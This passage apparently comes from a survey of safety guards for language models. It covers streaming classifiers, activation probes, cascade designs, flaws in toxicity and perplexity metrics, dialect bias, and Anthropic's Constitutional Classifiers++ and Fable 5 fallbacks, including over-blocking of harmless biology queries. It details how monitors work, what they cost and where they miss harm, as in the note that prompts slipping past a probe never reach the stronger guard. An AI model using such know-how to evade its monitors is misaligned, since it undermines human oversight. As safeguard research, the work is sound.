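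A streaming guard also avoids the rereading that added computation to CARE's checks, because it processes each token only once. The Qwen team therefore tried its streaming guard in place of CARE's original guard.

### Predicting where an answer is heading

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a guard called StreamGuard to estimate how harmful an unfinished answer is likely to become. For example, "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but most ways of finishing it would be harmful. Four language models each wrote four continuations of an unfinished answer, and Qwen3Guard scored the 16 results. The average score was the training target. If 12 continuations scored 1 and the other four scored 0, the target would be 0.75.

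StreamGuard's forecast is much like a control model's estimate of whether a text will turn out acceptable. StreamGuard uses the forecast only to decide when to stop, so an inaccurate one doesn't affect the wording of the answers it allows. But even if the forecast is accurate, stopping at 0.75 means that a quarter of the possible continuations would have been harmless.

In tests of models with eight billion parameters, StreamGuard had an average F1 score of 81.9 on answers, compared with 80.4 for the streaming Qwen3Guard and 83.6 for the Qwen guard that reads finished text. On the 813 answers with marked sentences, StreamGuard stopped 92.6 percent by the end of the first unsafe sentence and missed 4.9 percent entirely. The streaming Qwen3Guard stopped 89.9 percent by that point and missed 7.9 percent. Both wrongly flagged about 4.5 percent of harmless answers that used words typical of dangerous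 requests.

When StreamGuard was trained on the worst continuation instead of the average, it stopped 95.1 percent of harmful answers in time, but its false-positive rate on the deceptive harmless answers rose to 6.8 percent and its average F1 score fell to 79.0. Predicting harm earlier can therefore increase false positives, although the version trained on the average improved on Qwen3Guard without flagging more harmless text.

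A decision took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds, depending on the guard. This was 24 to 97 percent of the time an eight-billion-parameter chat model needed to write one token, but only 2 to 10 percent of the time a 70-billion-parameter model needed.

### Checking one sentence while the model writes the next

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a guard that holds new text in a buffer until a sentence is complete. The guard then checks the answer up to that point while the base model writes the next sentence, and the user sees only text that has passed. The team trained the guard on 62,000 full and partial conversations, with extra examples from around the point where an answer first becomes unsafe.

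The next table shows averages of the results Yu and colleagues report for five benchmarks. Each guard checked every answer one sentence at a time, and a harmless answer counted as wrongly flagged if the guard flagged it at any point. The last column gives the guards' average F1 scores on finished answers.

| Guard | Harmful answers caught within two sentences | Harmless answers flagged | F1 on finished answers |
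|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5% | 7.4% | 88.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | 69.6% | 9.3% | – |
| Qwen3Guard, finished-text version | 77.9% | 18.5% | 88.5 |
| WildGuard | 80.1% | 22.3% | 88.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 58.1% | 11.5% | 80.6 |
| GPT-5.5, without special training | 66.3% | 17.8% | 86.1 |

SentGuard, WildGuard and the finished-text version of Qwen3Guard are almost equally accurate on finished answers, but WildGuard flags three times as many harmless answers as SentGuard when reading sentence by sentence. This supports Li and colleagues' finding that a good score on finished text is a poor predictor of how a guard will behave partway through an answer.

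One of the five benchmarks is SentGuard's own, built the same way as its training data, and it exaggerates SentGuard's advantage. On the other four, SentGuard and the streaming Qwen3Guard have similar false-positive rates (8.1 and 8.5 percent), but SentGuard still catches more harmful answers within two sentences (91 percent compared with 78 percent). The two sentences are counted from the start of the answer rather than from where the harm begins, so a guard can get credit for reacting to a suspicious request before the answer contains anything harmful.

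Running the checks while the model writes removes most of the delay. The average answer in the timing test had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing for every check would add 576 milliseconds. At 160 tokens per second, the model takes 62.5 milliseconds to write the next ten-token chunk, so each check finishes before the chunk does, and only the final check adds its 36 milliseconds to the total time. At 320 tokens per second, the total delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds because a check takes longer than writing a chunk, which takes about 31 milliseconds.

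These figures compare when the whole answer is ready. The user also sees nothing until the first sentence has been written and checked. At 20 tokens per second, this takes about half a second for a ten-token sentence and much longer for a long one. Overlapping reduces the delay the guard adds but not the computation it needs, because the system still has to run the guard 16 times.

### Reusing the base model's activations

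A separate guard repeats the base model's processing of the text. An activation probe avoids this by computing a score from the base model's activations. SafeNudge's small classifier and the classifier in Einbinder and colleagues' filter both work this way. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the activations by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm.

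In the 2025 study *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic report that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet's inputs with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25 percent to the cost of running the system. They trained several cheaper monitors on about 70,000 artificial examples and compared how well they recognised prompts seeking information about biological weapons.

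One method retrained a copy of the base model's last layer to judge harm and reused the computation of all the earlier layers. Its estimated overhead was about 4 percent, and it did slightly better than a separate classifier with a 25 percent overhead. A linear probe with an overhead of about 0.1 percent did better than a separate model with a 2 percent overhead but worse than one with a 9 percent overhead. The overhead figures for the probe and the retrained layer are illustrative because Anthropic keeps its models' exact designs secret, but both methods clearly need far less computation than a separate model of similar accuracy.

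The probe gives each token a score and then smooths the scores:

smoothed score = 0.5 × this token's score + 0.5 × previous smoothed score

If harmless text has a steady score of 0.1, one token with a score of 0.9 raises the smoothed score only to 0.5. A second such token raises it to 0.7 and a third to 0.8. Smoothing therefore makes the probe less likely to react to a single alarming word. Such words are a common cause of false alarms in probes that act on the highest token score, according to *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026). Requiring several parts of the text to support the verdict raised detection by about 36 percent at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

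Anthropic's study is limited as evidence about streaming guards because it tested monitors only on prompts. Cunningham and colleagues expect probes to have a further speed advantage on outputs because they can run while the base model is writing. The people who wrote the attacks in the test data also had no access to the monitors, so the results don't show how well the monitors would resist someone trying to fool them. Anthropic's later Constitutional Classifiers++ uses activations to monitor generation.

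Probes for outputs are now fast as well. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that a probe with 12.6 million parameters, attached to a model with eight billion, ran in under a millisecond, while generation typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds. SingProbe reads activations from three layers of the base model and scores every token. It added less than 0.5 percent to the time per token with between one and 32 requests running at once.

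### Running a guard inside the decoding step

In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) tried to combine a probe's speed with a separate guard's accuracy. Their system, ToRA, runs the upper half of the base model twice at each step, once to write the next token and once to judge the text. Small trained additions to the weights adapt the second run for detecting harm. Both runs use the same stored record of earlier tokens, and the system loads the shared weights from memory only once.

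The tests used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small chat model, and compared ToRA with SingProbe and with a streaming Qwen3Guard of the same size as the chat model. Zibakhsh and colleagues set each guard's threshold so that it flagged no more than 5 percent, or no more than 1 percent, of a sample of harmless answers:

| Guard | Extra time per token | Harmful answers caught, 5% limit | Harmful answers caught, 1% limit |
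|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Qwen3Guard | 84–89% | 84.7% | 61.0% |
| SingProbe | 1.2–1.7% | 71.8% | 48.5% |
| ToRA | 2.8–4.0% | 83.6% | 59.5% |

ToRA was almost as accurate as the separate guard and took only slightly more time than the probe, but the team estimates that it increased the arithmetic by about 41 percent. In Anchored Decoding, by contrast, 2.6 percent more arithmetic made generation 10 percent slower. Because memory speed limits decoding, a device that serves one user has enough idle processor time for ToRA's extra calculations. A busy server uses that time for other users' requests, so ToRA's advantage may shrink there.

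The *SingProbe Technical Report* reports better results for SingProbe, which outperformed the streaming Qwen3Guard at locating harmful text. Its main tests used larger base models, and the probe became more accurate as the base model improved. Some of the difference may also come from the labels because, as Zibakhsh and colleagues point out, the same language model labelled both SingProbe's training data and the benchmark on which SingProbe did best.

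Thresholds don't transfer perfectly between datasets. With thresholds set to flag at most 5 percent of harmless answers in one sample, the separate guard flagged 8.6 percent of harmless answers from another dataset, and ToRA flagged 8.3 percent.

### When harmful text is rare

Harmful text makes up a far larger share of guard benchmarks than of a chatbot's normal output. About 44 percent of the answers in Li and colleagues' dataset are harmful. Precision and F1 depend heavily on this share, so a guard can score well on a benchmark even if most of its alarms in ordinary use would be false.

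Suppose a guard catches 90 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. On a benchmark with 1,000 answers of each kind, it flags 900 harmful answers and 50 harmless ones, which gives it a precision of 95 percent and an F1 score of 92. If the same guard reads a million answers from a chatbot, of which one in 1,000 is harmful, it catches 900 harmful answers but also stops 49,950 harmless ones. Fewer than 2 percent of its alarms are then correct, and its F1 score is about 3.5.

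SingProbe's results show a milder version of this effect. Its average F1 score was 87 on prepared answers. When the base model wrote its own answers to prompts from safety benchmarks, the score fell to 65, even though 96 percent of SingProbe's verdicts were correct. The *SingProbe Technical Report* attributes the low score mainly to the small number of harmful answers. The reference labels were also less certain in this test because they came from a majority vote of other guards.

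The rate of false alarms also depends on what people ask. The Sing Team had models answer mathematics problems, programming exercises, science questions and general requests, and the streaming guards flagged about 0.01 to 0.07 percent of the answers. The eight-billion-parameter streaming Qwen3Guard flagged 0.05 or 0.06 percent, depending on its settings. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the same guard flagged 9.3 percent of harmless answers, a rate more than 150 times as high. With a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent, the guard in the example would stop about 500 harmless answers in a million instead of 49,950, and 64 percent of its alarms would be correct.

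Real conversations probably fall somewhere between tests on school mathematics, which rarely resembles a dangerous request, and safety benchmarks, which deliberately include harmless text that does. Conversations with someone writing a crime novel or asking about an overdose are closer to the safety benchmarks. Neither kind of test measures how common such conversations are, so neither can be used to predict how often a guard would interrupt a service's users.

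A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful text through. In the ToRA experiments, lowering the allowed false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent cut the separate guard's detection rate from 84.7 to 61.0 percent. In the example, a 1 percent false-alarm rate would still result in almost 10,000 interrupted answers.

Another option is to have a stronger guard review only what a lighter one flags. If a probe with an overhead of 0.1 percent passes 5 percent of the traffic to a guard as large as the base model, the total overhead is about 5.1 percent. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests on prompts, this arrangement used less than a tenth of the compute needed to run the strongest classifier on everything, with little loss of accuracy. It was sometimes slightly more accurate than the strongest classifier alone, because the two made different mistakes. However, it is easier to attack,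 because a harmful prompt that gets past the probe never reaches the stronger guard.

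## Human ratings and audits of the automatic scores

Researchers mostly measure the quality losses from control models as rises in perplexity and the safety gains as falls in a toxicity score. Automatic models compute both figures, and people who read the same texts don't always agree with them.

### What perplexity misses

Repetition lowers perplexity because a phrase becomes easy to predict once it has appeared. Suppose a scoring model gives each token of a five-token phrase a probability of 0.05 the first time and 0.9 every time after that. The phrase has a perplexity of 20 when written once and about 2 when written five times in a row, though readers would be unlikely to prefer the longer text.

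Dong and colleagues print a repetitive sample of unguarded GPT-2 text. The prompt describes a man shouting abuse, and GPT-2 repeats the same curse five times before the story moves on. GeDi's continuation of the same prompt curses twice and then describes an assault in mostly ordinary prose. Their perplexities are close, at 15.8 for GPT-2 and 14.61 for GeDi. The GPT-2 sample doesn't prove that repetition explains the model's low average perplexity of 5.60 in that test, because the sample's perplexity is nearly three times that average.

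*Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which introduced CriticControl, provides better evidence. It compared methods that make GPT-2 Medium write about a given topic. It also reported the number of different words divided by the length of the text, and a classifier's score for grammar. WDEC is an earlier control method.

| Method | Perplexity | Grammar | Different words |
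|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 14.06 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| WDEC | 67.53 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| PPLM | 62.66 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| FUDGE | 69.08 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| CriticControl | 17.19 | 0.83 | 0.49 |

GPT-2 has the lowest perplexity, but its text is less varied and less grammatical than that of PPLM, FUDGE or CriticControl. WDEC and FUDGE have almost the same perplexity but very different grammar scores. CriticControl and FUDGE differ fourfold in perplexity, but annotators only modestly preferred CriticControl. They found it more fluent 46 percent of the time, FUDGE 34 percent and neither 20 percent.

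Perplexity also depends on the scoring model. *Air-Decoding* (2023) uses GPT-2 Large, while Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 XL to score DExperts. GPT-2 XL is a larger version of the base model in that experiment, which gives an advantage to text generated without a control model. The larger GPT-2 tends to assign high probability to the base model's word choices, so a control model that changes them will usually raise perplexity, whether or not the new words are worse.

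Prompts and decoding settings also affect perplexity. GeDi's perplexity is 28.96 in one study, 60.03 in another and 201.07 in a third. The results still differ after dividing each by the perplexity of unguarded GPT-2 in the same study, which gives ratios of 5.2, 2.4 and 3.4.

Perplexity is also harder to interpret after a toxic prompt, because more abuse is often the most predictable continuation and a safeguard raises perplexity by avoiding it. Suppose the scoring model gives a curse a probability of 0.4 and a harmless alternative 0.02. In a 20-token text, choosing the alternative once raises perplexity by 16 percent if nothing else changes. Five such choices would more than double it.

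### When readers and perplexity disagree

Kwak, Kim and Hwang (2022), in *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space*, report a direct clash between perplexity and human ratings. Their system, ADLM, adds a trained layer to GPT-2 instead of running separate control models. The layer produces two sets of logits, one for non-toxic text and one for toxic text. If a token's non-toxic logit is the lower of the two, the system reduces it further:

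new logit = non-toxic logit + 4 × (non-toxic logit − toxic logit)

A token with a non-toxic logit of 2 and a toxic logit of 3 gets a final logit of −2. All other tokens keep their non-toxic logits. On toxic prompts, ADLM had a toxicity probability of 12 percent, compared with 88 percent for GPT-2 alone, 32 percent for DExperts and 17 percent for GeDi. ADLM generated 100 texts in 5.5 seconds, while GPT-2 took 3.6 seconds and DExperts took 24.

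The paper describes ADLM's perplexity as 109 percent higher than DExperts'. But its table lists 159.66 for ADLM and 95.58 for DExperts, which makes ADLM's 67 percent higher. The 109 percent is probably ADLM's increase over GPT-2 on selected samples, because the same row gives a 53 percent increase for DExperts.

Forty-five people then rated continuations that ADLM, DExperts and GeDi had generated for 20 prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5. They found ADLM's text more grammatical and fluent than text from the other two, and about equally coherent, even though DExperts had scored much better on perplexity.

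The disagreement is probably smaller than these results suggest. The perplexities appear to come from toxic prompts only, while the prompts for the human ratings came from a pool that was half non-toxic. Kwak and colleagues acknowledge that ADLM may write incoherent text to avoid toxicity after a toxic prompt, which would rightly raise its perplexity. With only 20 texts per system, a few odd ones could also change the ranking, even with many raters. Nobody rated unguarded GPT-2, so the ratings can't show whether ADLM preserved its fluency. ADLM's average rating of 3.39 falls between "limited" and "understandable" on the scale.

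Liu and colleagues did include unguarded text, pairing continuations by DExperts with continuations by GPT-2. Three raters compared each pair, with two pairs for each of 120 non-toxic prompts. The raters found the two models equally fluent, although DExperts' perplexity was 27 percent higher. This fits the ratings that Yang and colleagues collected for UDDIA, in which DExperts scored only slightly below GPT-2. A rise in perplexity of about a quarter is evidently hard to notice in a text of 20 tokens.

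Larger losses in quality are easier to notice. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 80 percent of annotators found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt than GPT-2's. Raters also found text from GeDi, PPLM and output filtering less fluent than GPT-2's. For GeDi, the human ratings agree with the automatic score, since it more than doubled perplexity in Liu and colleagues' test.

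### Toxicity scores after strong detoxification

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, asked how well the toxicity score holds up once a safeguard has pushed it very low. They worked at DeepMind with a language model of 1.4 billion parameters and tried three safeguards. The first removed toxic documents from the training data, the second was PPLM, and the third generated up to four continuations and returned the first that a classifier considered almost certainly harmless, or the least toxic if none passed. These are the toxicity probabilities according to Perspective API:

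| Safeguard | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 87% |
| PPLM | 25% | 76% |
| Strictest training filter | 17% | 41% |
| Output filter | 5% | 31% |
| All three together | 1% | 8% |

At least three annotators judged each of 300 continuations per system, in a sample that deliberately overrepresented texts with high automatic scores. On average, people gave lower toxicity ratings to systems with lower automatic scores, so the safeguards did reduce toxicity.

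The automatic score was much less reliable for individual texts. Among continuations that scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer toxic than the scores implied, and the gap widened as the safeguards became stronger. After strong detoxification, most of the texts that Perspective API rated as probably toxic were false positives. One, which scored 0.90, described a pale ale, and another, which scored 0.95, advertised double bass and bassoon lessons. The evidence is thinnest for the three safeguards combined, because only three texts then scored above 0.75.

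This effect arises partly because a strong safeguard makes harmful text rare. When harmful text is rare, false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms, as with guard models. Lowering the score further could then mean removing harmless text.

Some kinds of harmless text are more likely than others to be wrongly scored as toxic. With the strictest training filter, 30 percent of the continuations that scored above 0.5 for toxicity contained the word "gay", compared with 4 percent for the unfiltered model. One of the researchers inspected 50 continuations and considered 32 percent of them false positives, 34 percent toxic and the rest unclear.

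Welbl and colleagues found little effect on writing quality. Annotators' average scores for grammar and comprehensibility stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, and scores for consistency with the prompt changed by at most four points. PPLM raised consistency from 0.92 to 0.96, but the researchers had removed its most repetitive samples before the rating. The test was also better suited to detecting broken sentences than dull ones, since the original model scored 0.98 for both grammar and comprehensibility.

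### Unequal effects on dialects and groups

An average can hide drops in quality that mainly affect certain groups. Welbl and colleagues measured how well the models predicted existing text about or by different groups, using loss per token, the natural logarithm of perplexity. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well. Training on filtered data raised loss more for the sentences about women. It also raised loss more for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in a variety closer to standard American English.

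These losses came from filtering the training data, so they don't show what a safeguard does during generation. For output filters, loss would be a poor test anyway. Suppose a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε. Each text then keeps at least ε times its original probability, and over n tokens,

increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n

If ε is one in 100 million and the text has 100 tokens, loss can rise by at most 0.18, or a 20 percent rise in perplexity. A filter could reject almost every text that mentions women and still pass a test based on perplexity.

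Xu and colleagues tested PPLM and GeDi, which act during generation, on GPT-2 Medium. They also tested further training on non-toxic text and a filter that kept the least toxic of ten outputs. Their test texts included non-toxic tweets in African American English, each paired with an equivalent in the more standard variety, and 1,000 non-toxic tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the texts in the more standard variety and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minority identities.

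Without control, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English tweets as on their equivalents. This ratio approached 400 as Xu and colleagues increased the strength of GeDi's control. Perplexity was measured on existing text, as in the Wikipedia test of DExperts and UDDIA, so the ratio doesn't mean that GeDi's own writing became hundreds of times worse.

Xu and colleagues had each system continue the first halves of 50 tweets in African American English and 50 in standard English, writing 30 tokens for each. For each prompt, three crowdworkers compared a detoxified continuation with one from unguarded GPT-2. All the safeguards reduced toxicity, but they lowered quality, especially relevance to the prompt, more for African American English. Raters preferred GeDi's continuation for relevance half as often after those prompts as after the standard English ones.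 In one example, GeDi continued a tweet in African American English with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the comments used for training. Annotators unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so a classifier can learn to treat the dialect or the name of a minority group as a sign of toxicity. A control model trained on these labels steers the output away from both. They argue that speakers of the dialect might have to switch to standard English to get good answers.

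The audit was small, and part of the damage arose because safeguards trained on comments were applied to tweets. The pattern also doesn't hold for every method and measure. In Yang and colleagues' dialect test, DExperts raised the perplexity of its own continuations by a slightly smaller proportion after prompts in African American English than after prompts in standard English.

The automatic toxicity scores used to judge such systems have similar biases. They gave Welbl and colleagues' original model a toxicity probability of 72 percent after tweets in African American English and 59 percent after tweets in standard English. Human annotators rated the two sets of continuations almost equally toxic, averaging 0.11 and 0.10. Later studies reviewed by Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective API also overrates the toxicity of LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs, while missing some hatred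 aimed at minorities. One study found that German text gets higher scores than comparable text in other languages. In another, an abusive word scored 0.10 in Hindi and 0.97 in English. Outsiders can't explain these differences because Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, didn't document who labelled the training data or how.

### Perspective API's changes and closure

Jigsaw retrained Perspective API without announcing every change, which makes comparisons over time unfair in a way that a constant bias would not. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* in February 2023 and found that the number rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was unchanged.

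They then rescored outputs from the 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark less than a year old. In the ranking by share of toxic outputs, 24 models changed place, including one OpenAI model that rose from 35th to 23rd.

The changes also affected experiments on control models. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored UDDIA's continuations a few months after the UDDIA paper was accepted, their maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236. Yang and colleagues had scored UDDIA's text themselves but copied the results for DExperts, GeDi and PPLM from the 2021 experiments, so they compared scores from different versions of the classifier. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods together, UDDIA did worse relative to the others, and further training on non-toxic text did better. Most of the other methods kept their relative positions.

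Rescoring only the continuations can introduce another error. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and many keep the prompts' original labels. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this makes models look less toxic than when the same version of the scorer rates both the prompts and the continuations.

Hartmann and colleagues, who reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API, also warn about circular testing. Researchers sometimes used the service both to select training data and to grade the resulting model, so a system can score well by learning the classifier's mistakes. They name DExperts as an example, but Liu and colleagues trained its two controllers on comments labelled by people. The criticism applies better to a rival method in the same experiment, which further trained a model on the 2 percent of web documents that Perspective API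 scored as least toxic. Welbl and colleagues avoided the problem by using a separate classifier for their output filter.

After December 31, 2026, nobody will be able to use Perspective API to rescore old texts or score new ones. Jigsaw is offering no direct help with moving to a replacement and says there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, collected between May and August 2026. The service never identified its model versions, so they recorded the time of each query. Researchers will be able to use the archive to compare another classifier with Perspective API on those texts, but not to score a new system's output.

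Researchers can still partly repeat the old experiments by taking the published continuations, or running the methods again, and scoring all the text with one fixed version of a classifier. This would show, for example, whether DExperts still beats GeDi, but the new scores wouldn't be comparable with the published ones. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or openly available classifiers checked against human judgement.

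Detoxify is the obvious replacement for Perspective API, and Saglam and Kalogerias used it as a second classifier to evaluate TIDE. Its developers trained it on data from three competitions organised by Jigsaw, which also developed Perspective API, so it uses Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Its agreement with Perspective API on TIDE is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement from an unrelated classifier would have been. Detoxify's developers also warn that it may be biased against vulnerable minorities.

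## Evidence from deployed systems

Companies that run safeguards on live chatbots can measure refusals and computing costs in real conversations instead of on benchmark prompts. But they choose which figures to publish, and outsiders usually can't check them. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures. Its classifiers detect help with weapons and hacking rather than toxic or copied text, but they also check answers while the model is still writing them.

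### The first Constitutional Classifiers

In 2025 Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of guard models. One screened the user's prompt, and the other checked the answer as it was generated. They are named after a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. For example, the rules allow Claude to help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. Anthropic used these rules to generate artificial training examples.

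Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system cut the share of successful attacks in its tests from 86 to 4.4 percent. It also used 23.7 percent more computation and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million.

### A cascade of classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt the system. The original classifiers examined prompts and answers separately, so they could miss harm that was visible only in the two together. The team replaced them with an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer alongside the prompt. This made the system harder to defeat but took 50 percent more computation than the team's own version of the earlier design, so they looked for ways to run this large classifier less often.

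The final system is a cascade, in which an inexpensive check decides what a more expensive one needs to read. A probe scores the base model's activations at every token. When its smoothed score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier that Anthropic built by further training Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller chat models. The final score combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

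Both scores are logits, so a positive number means that harm is more likely than not. Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −4. The final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7. If the system blocked everything above zero, it would stop this answer using the probe alone but let it continue using the final score.

Users don't notice when the probe escalates an exchange, so the probe can raise many false alarms without causing many refusals. Anthropic tried the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent of queries, so the second stage cleared about 99 percent of the exchanges the probe escalated.

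The team compared four designs, measuring computation relative to their version of the earlier system, which they set at 100. The last column shows how many serious weaknesses hired testers found per million attempts to defeat each system.

| System | Relative computation | Queries refused | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 19 |
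| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 9 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5 |

The paper's abstract reports a 40-fold saving in computation, which compares the final system with the exchange classifier, the design in the table that uses the most computation. Compared with the earlier system, the saving is about 29-fold.

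Part of the reduction comes from better software and a newer classifier, which alone cut the exchange classifier's compute by a factor of three, to about 50 on the table's scale. Running that classifier on 5.5 percent of the traffic would take about 2.75, close to the reported total of 3.5. The probe itself uses almost no compute. For an open 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate four-billion-parameter model needs about eight billion operations.

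In the version of Anthropic's system with two separate classifiers, the small one processed all the text and accounted for about 77 percent of the added computation. Replacing it with a probe removed most of that computation. OpenAI's two-stage system, which Cunningham and colleagues describe briefly, also begins with a fast classifier, but it checks whether the text is about a sensitive subject such as biology, while Anthropic's first stage checks for attempts to defeat the safeguards.

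Anthropic puts the final overhead at about 1 percent "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". This roughly agrees with the table, since 3.5 percent of the earlier 23.7 percent overhead is 0.8 percent. But the month-long trial used Sonnet 4.5, and the percentage depends on which model the system protects, because the second classifier needs the same computation to read a given text whichever model wrote it. If the protected model needed only a fifth of the computation that Opus 4 does, the same classifier would add about 5 percent. Cunningham and colleagues report computation but not how long a user waits when the system escalates an exchange.

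### What the refusal rates count

Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. But in the table, the team's version of the earlier system refused only 0.073 percent of production queries, and the final design refused about a third fewer than that. Both intermediate designs refused even fewer, so the probe doesn't seem to have reduced refusals, though it saved a lot of computation. The four systems protected different models at different times, and some of the differences between them may come from what people asked.

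The December trial was a shadow deployment, meaning the system scored real conversations but didn't act on the scores. It would have refused 0.05 percent of queries, or 500 per million. Anthropic's summary describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper reports it as a share of all queries. The flagged queries include any genuine requests for help with weapons, so there were at most 500 false positives per million.

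Most of the flags could still be mistakes, because genuine requests for help with weapons are probably rare. Neither publication reports how many flags were correct, and someone would have to read the conversations to find out.

An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused. The team found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did. A toxicologist could be refused every week while someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and letters might never be, and the overall rate would be the same as if those refusals were spread evenly across users.

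The final system seems to protect about as well as the ones that need more computation. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. They would have found about 3.7 at the earlier system's rate and about 1.7 at the two-classifier version's rate. One discovery is too few to show that the final design is stronger than the intermediate ones, but it gives no sign that using less computation weakened it.

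### Claude Fable 5 and its fallbacks

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with much broader classifiers. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which the company offered only to selected organisations because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. When a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Opus 4.8 also answered in cases of suspected distillation, the use of Claude's answers to train a competing model.

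In this kind of handover, called a fallback, the user still gets an answer, which Anthropic considers far better than a refusal, but it comes from a weaker model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the effect depends on how someone uses Fable. The web, desktop and mobile apps switch models automatically and show the user which one answered. Requests that developers send from their own programs are blocked by default, with a stated reason, unless the developer turns on automatic fallback. A false positive can therefore lower the quality of a chat user's answer, or leave a developer without an answer if fallback is off.

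In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5 percent of sessions had a fallback. This is hard to compare with the December trial's rate of 0.05 percent of requests, because a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and the classifiers flagged them independently, 5 percent of sessions would correspond to about 0.26 percent of requests, roughly five times the December rate. The true figure depends on how long sessions are and whether flagged requests cluster in a few of them.

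Users soon found harmless requests that triggered a fallback to a weaker model. A journalist for Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" and got the weaker model, but the same question got a normal answer the next day (*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*). Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

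Much of this was deliberate. Dianne Penn, who leads product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate work would go to Opus 4.8 (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*). In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It argues that harmful and beneficial biology can look alike, since making a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. A more precise classifier would have taken weeks or months to develop, and Anthropic preferred to release the model for other uses in the meantime.

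The false positives at launch were thus partly due to the early release. They are weak evidence of how accurate a classifier could be with more preparation, and a study that treated them as unavoidable would overstate the false-positive rate of streaming guards.

### How much performance a fallback loses

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, so comparing their scores gives an unusually direct measure of what the safeguards cost. These are the shares of tasks that each model completed in Anthropic's tests:

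| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 95.5% | 95.0% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software repairs) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

The safeguards barely changed the scores on three of the tests. On Terminal-Bench, 20.9 percent of the 445 trials triggered a fallback, and Opus 4.8 finished those tasks. Fable scored 3.7 points lower than Mythos and lost about 70 percent of its underlying model's advantage over Opus, even though most trials never fell back.

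If the fallbacks caused the whole difference, they lowered the success rate in the affected trials by about 18 percentage points. This estimate is rough because, with so few trials, chance alone could shift the gap between the two scores by a couple of points. It still shows how a large loss on a minority of tasks can produce a modest average loss. Anthropic published no separate result for Fable on another test, ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled version. The cybersecurity classifiers block this kind of work.

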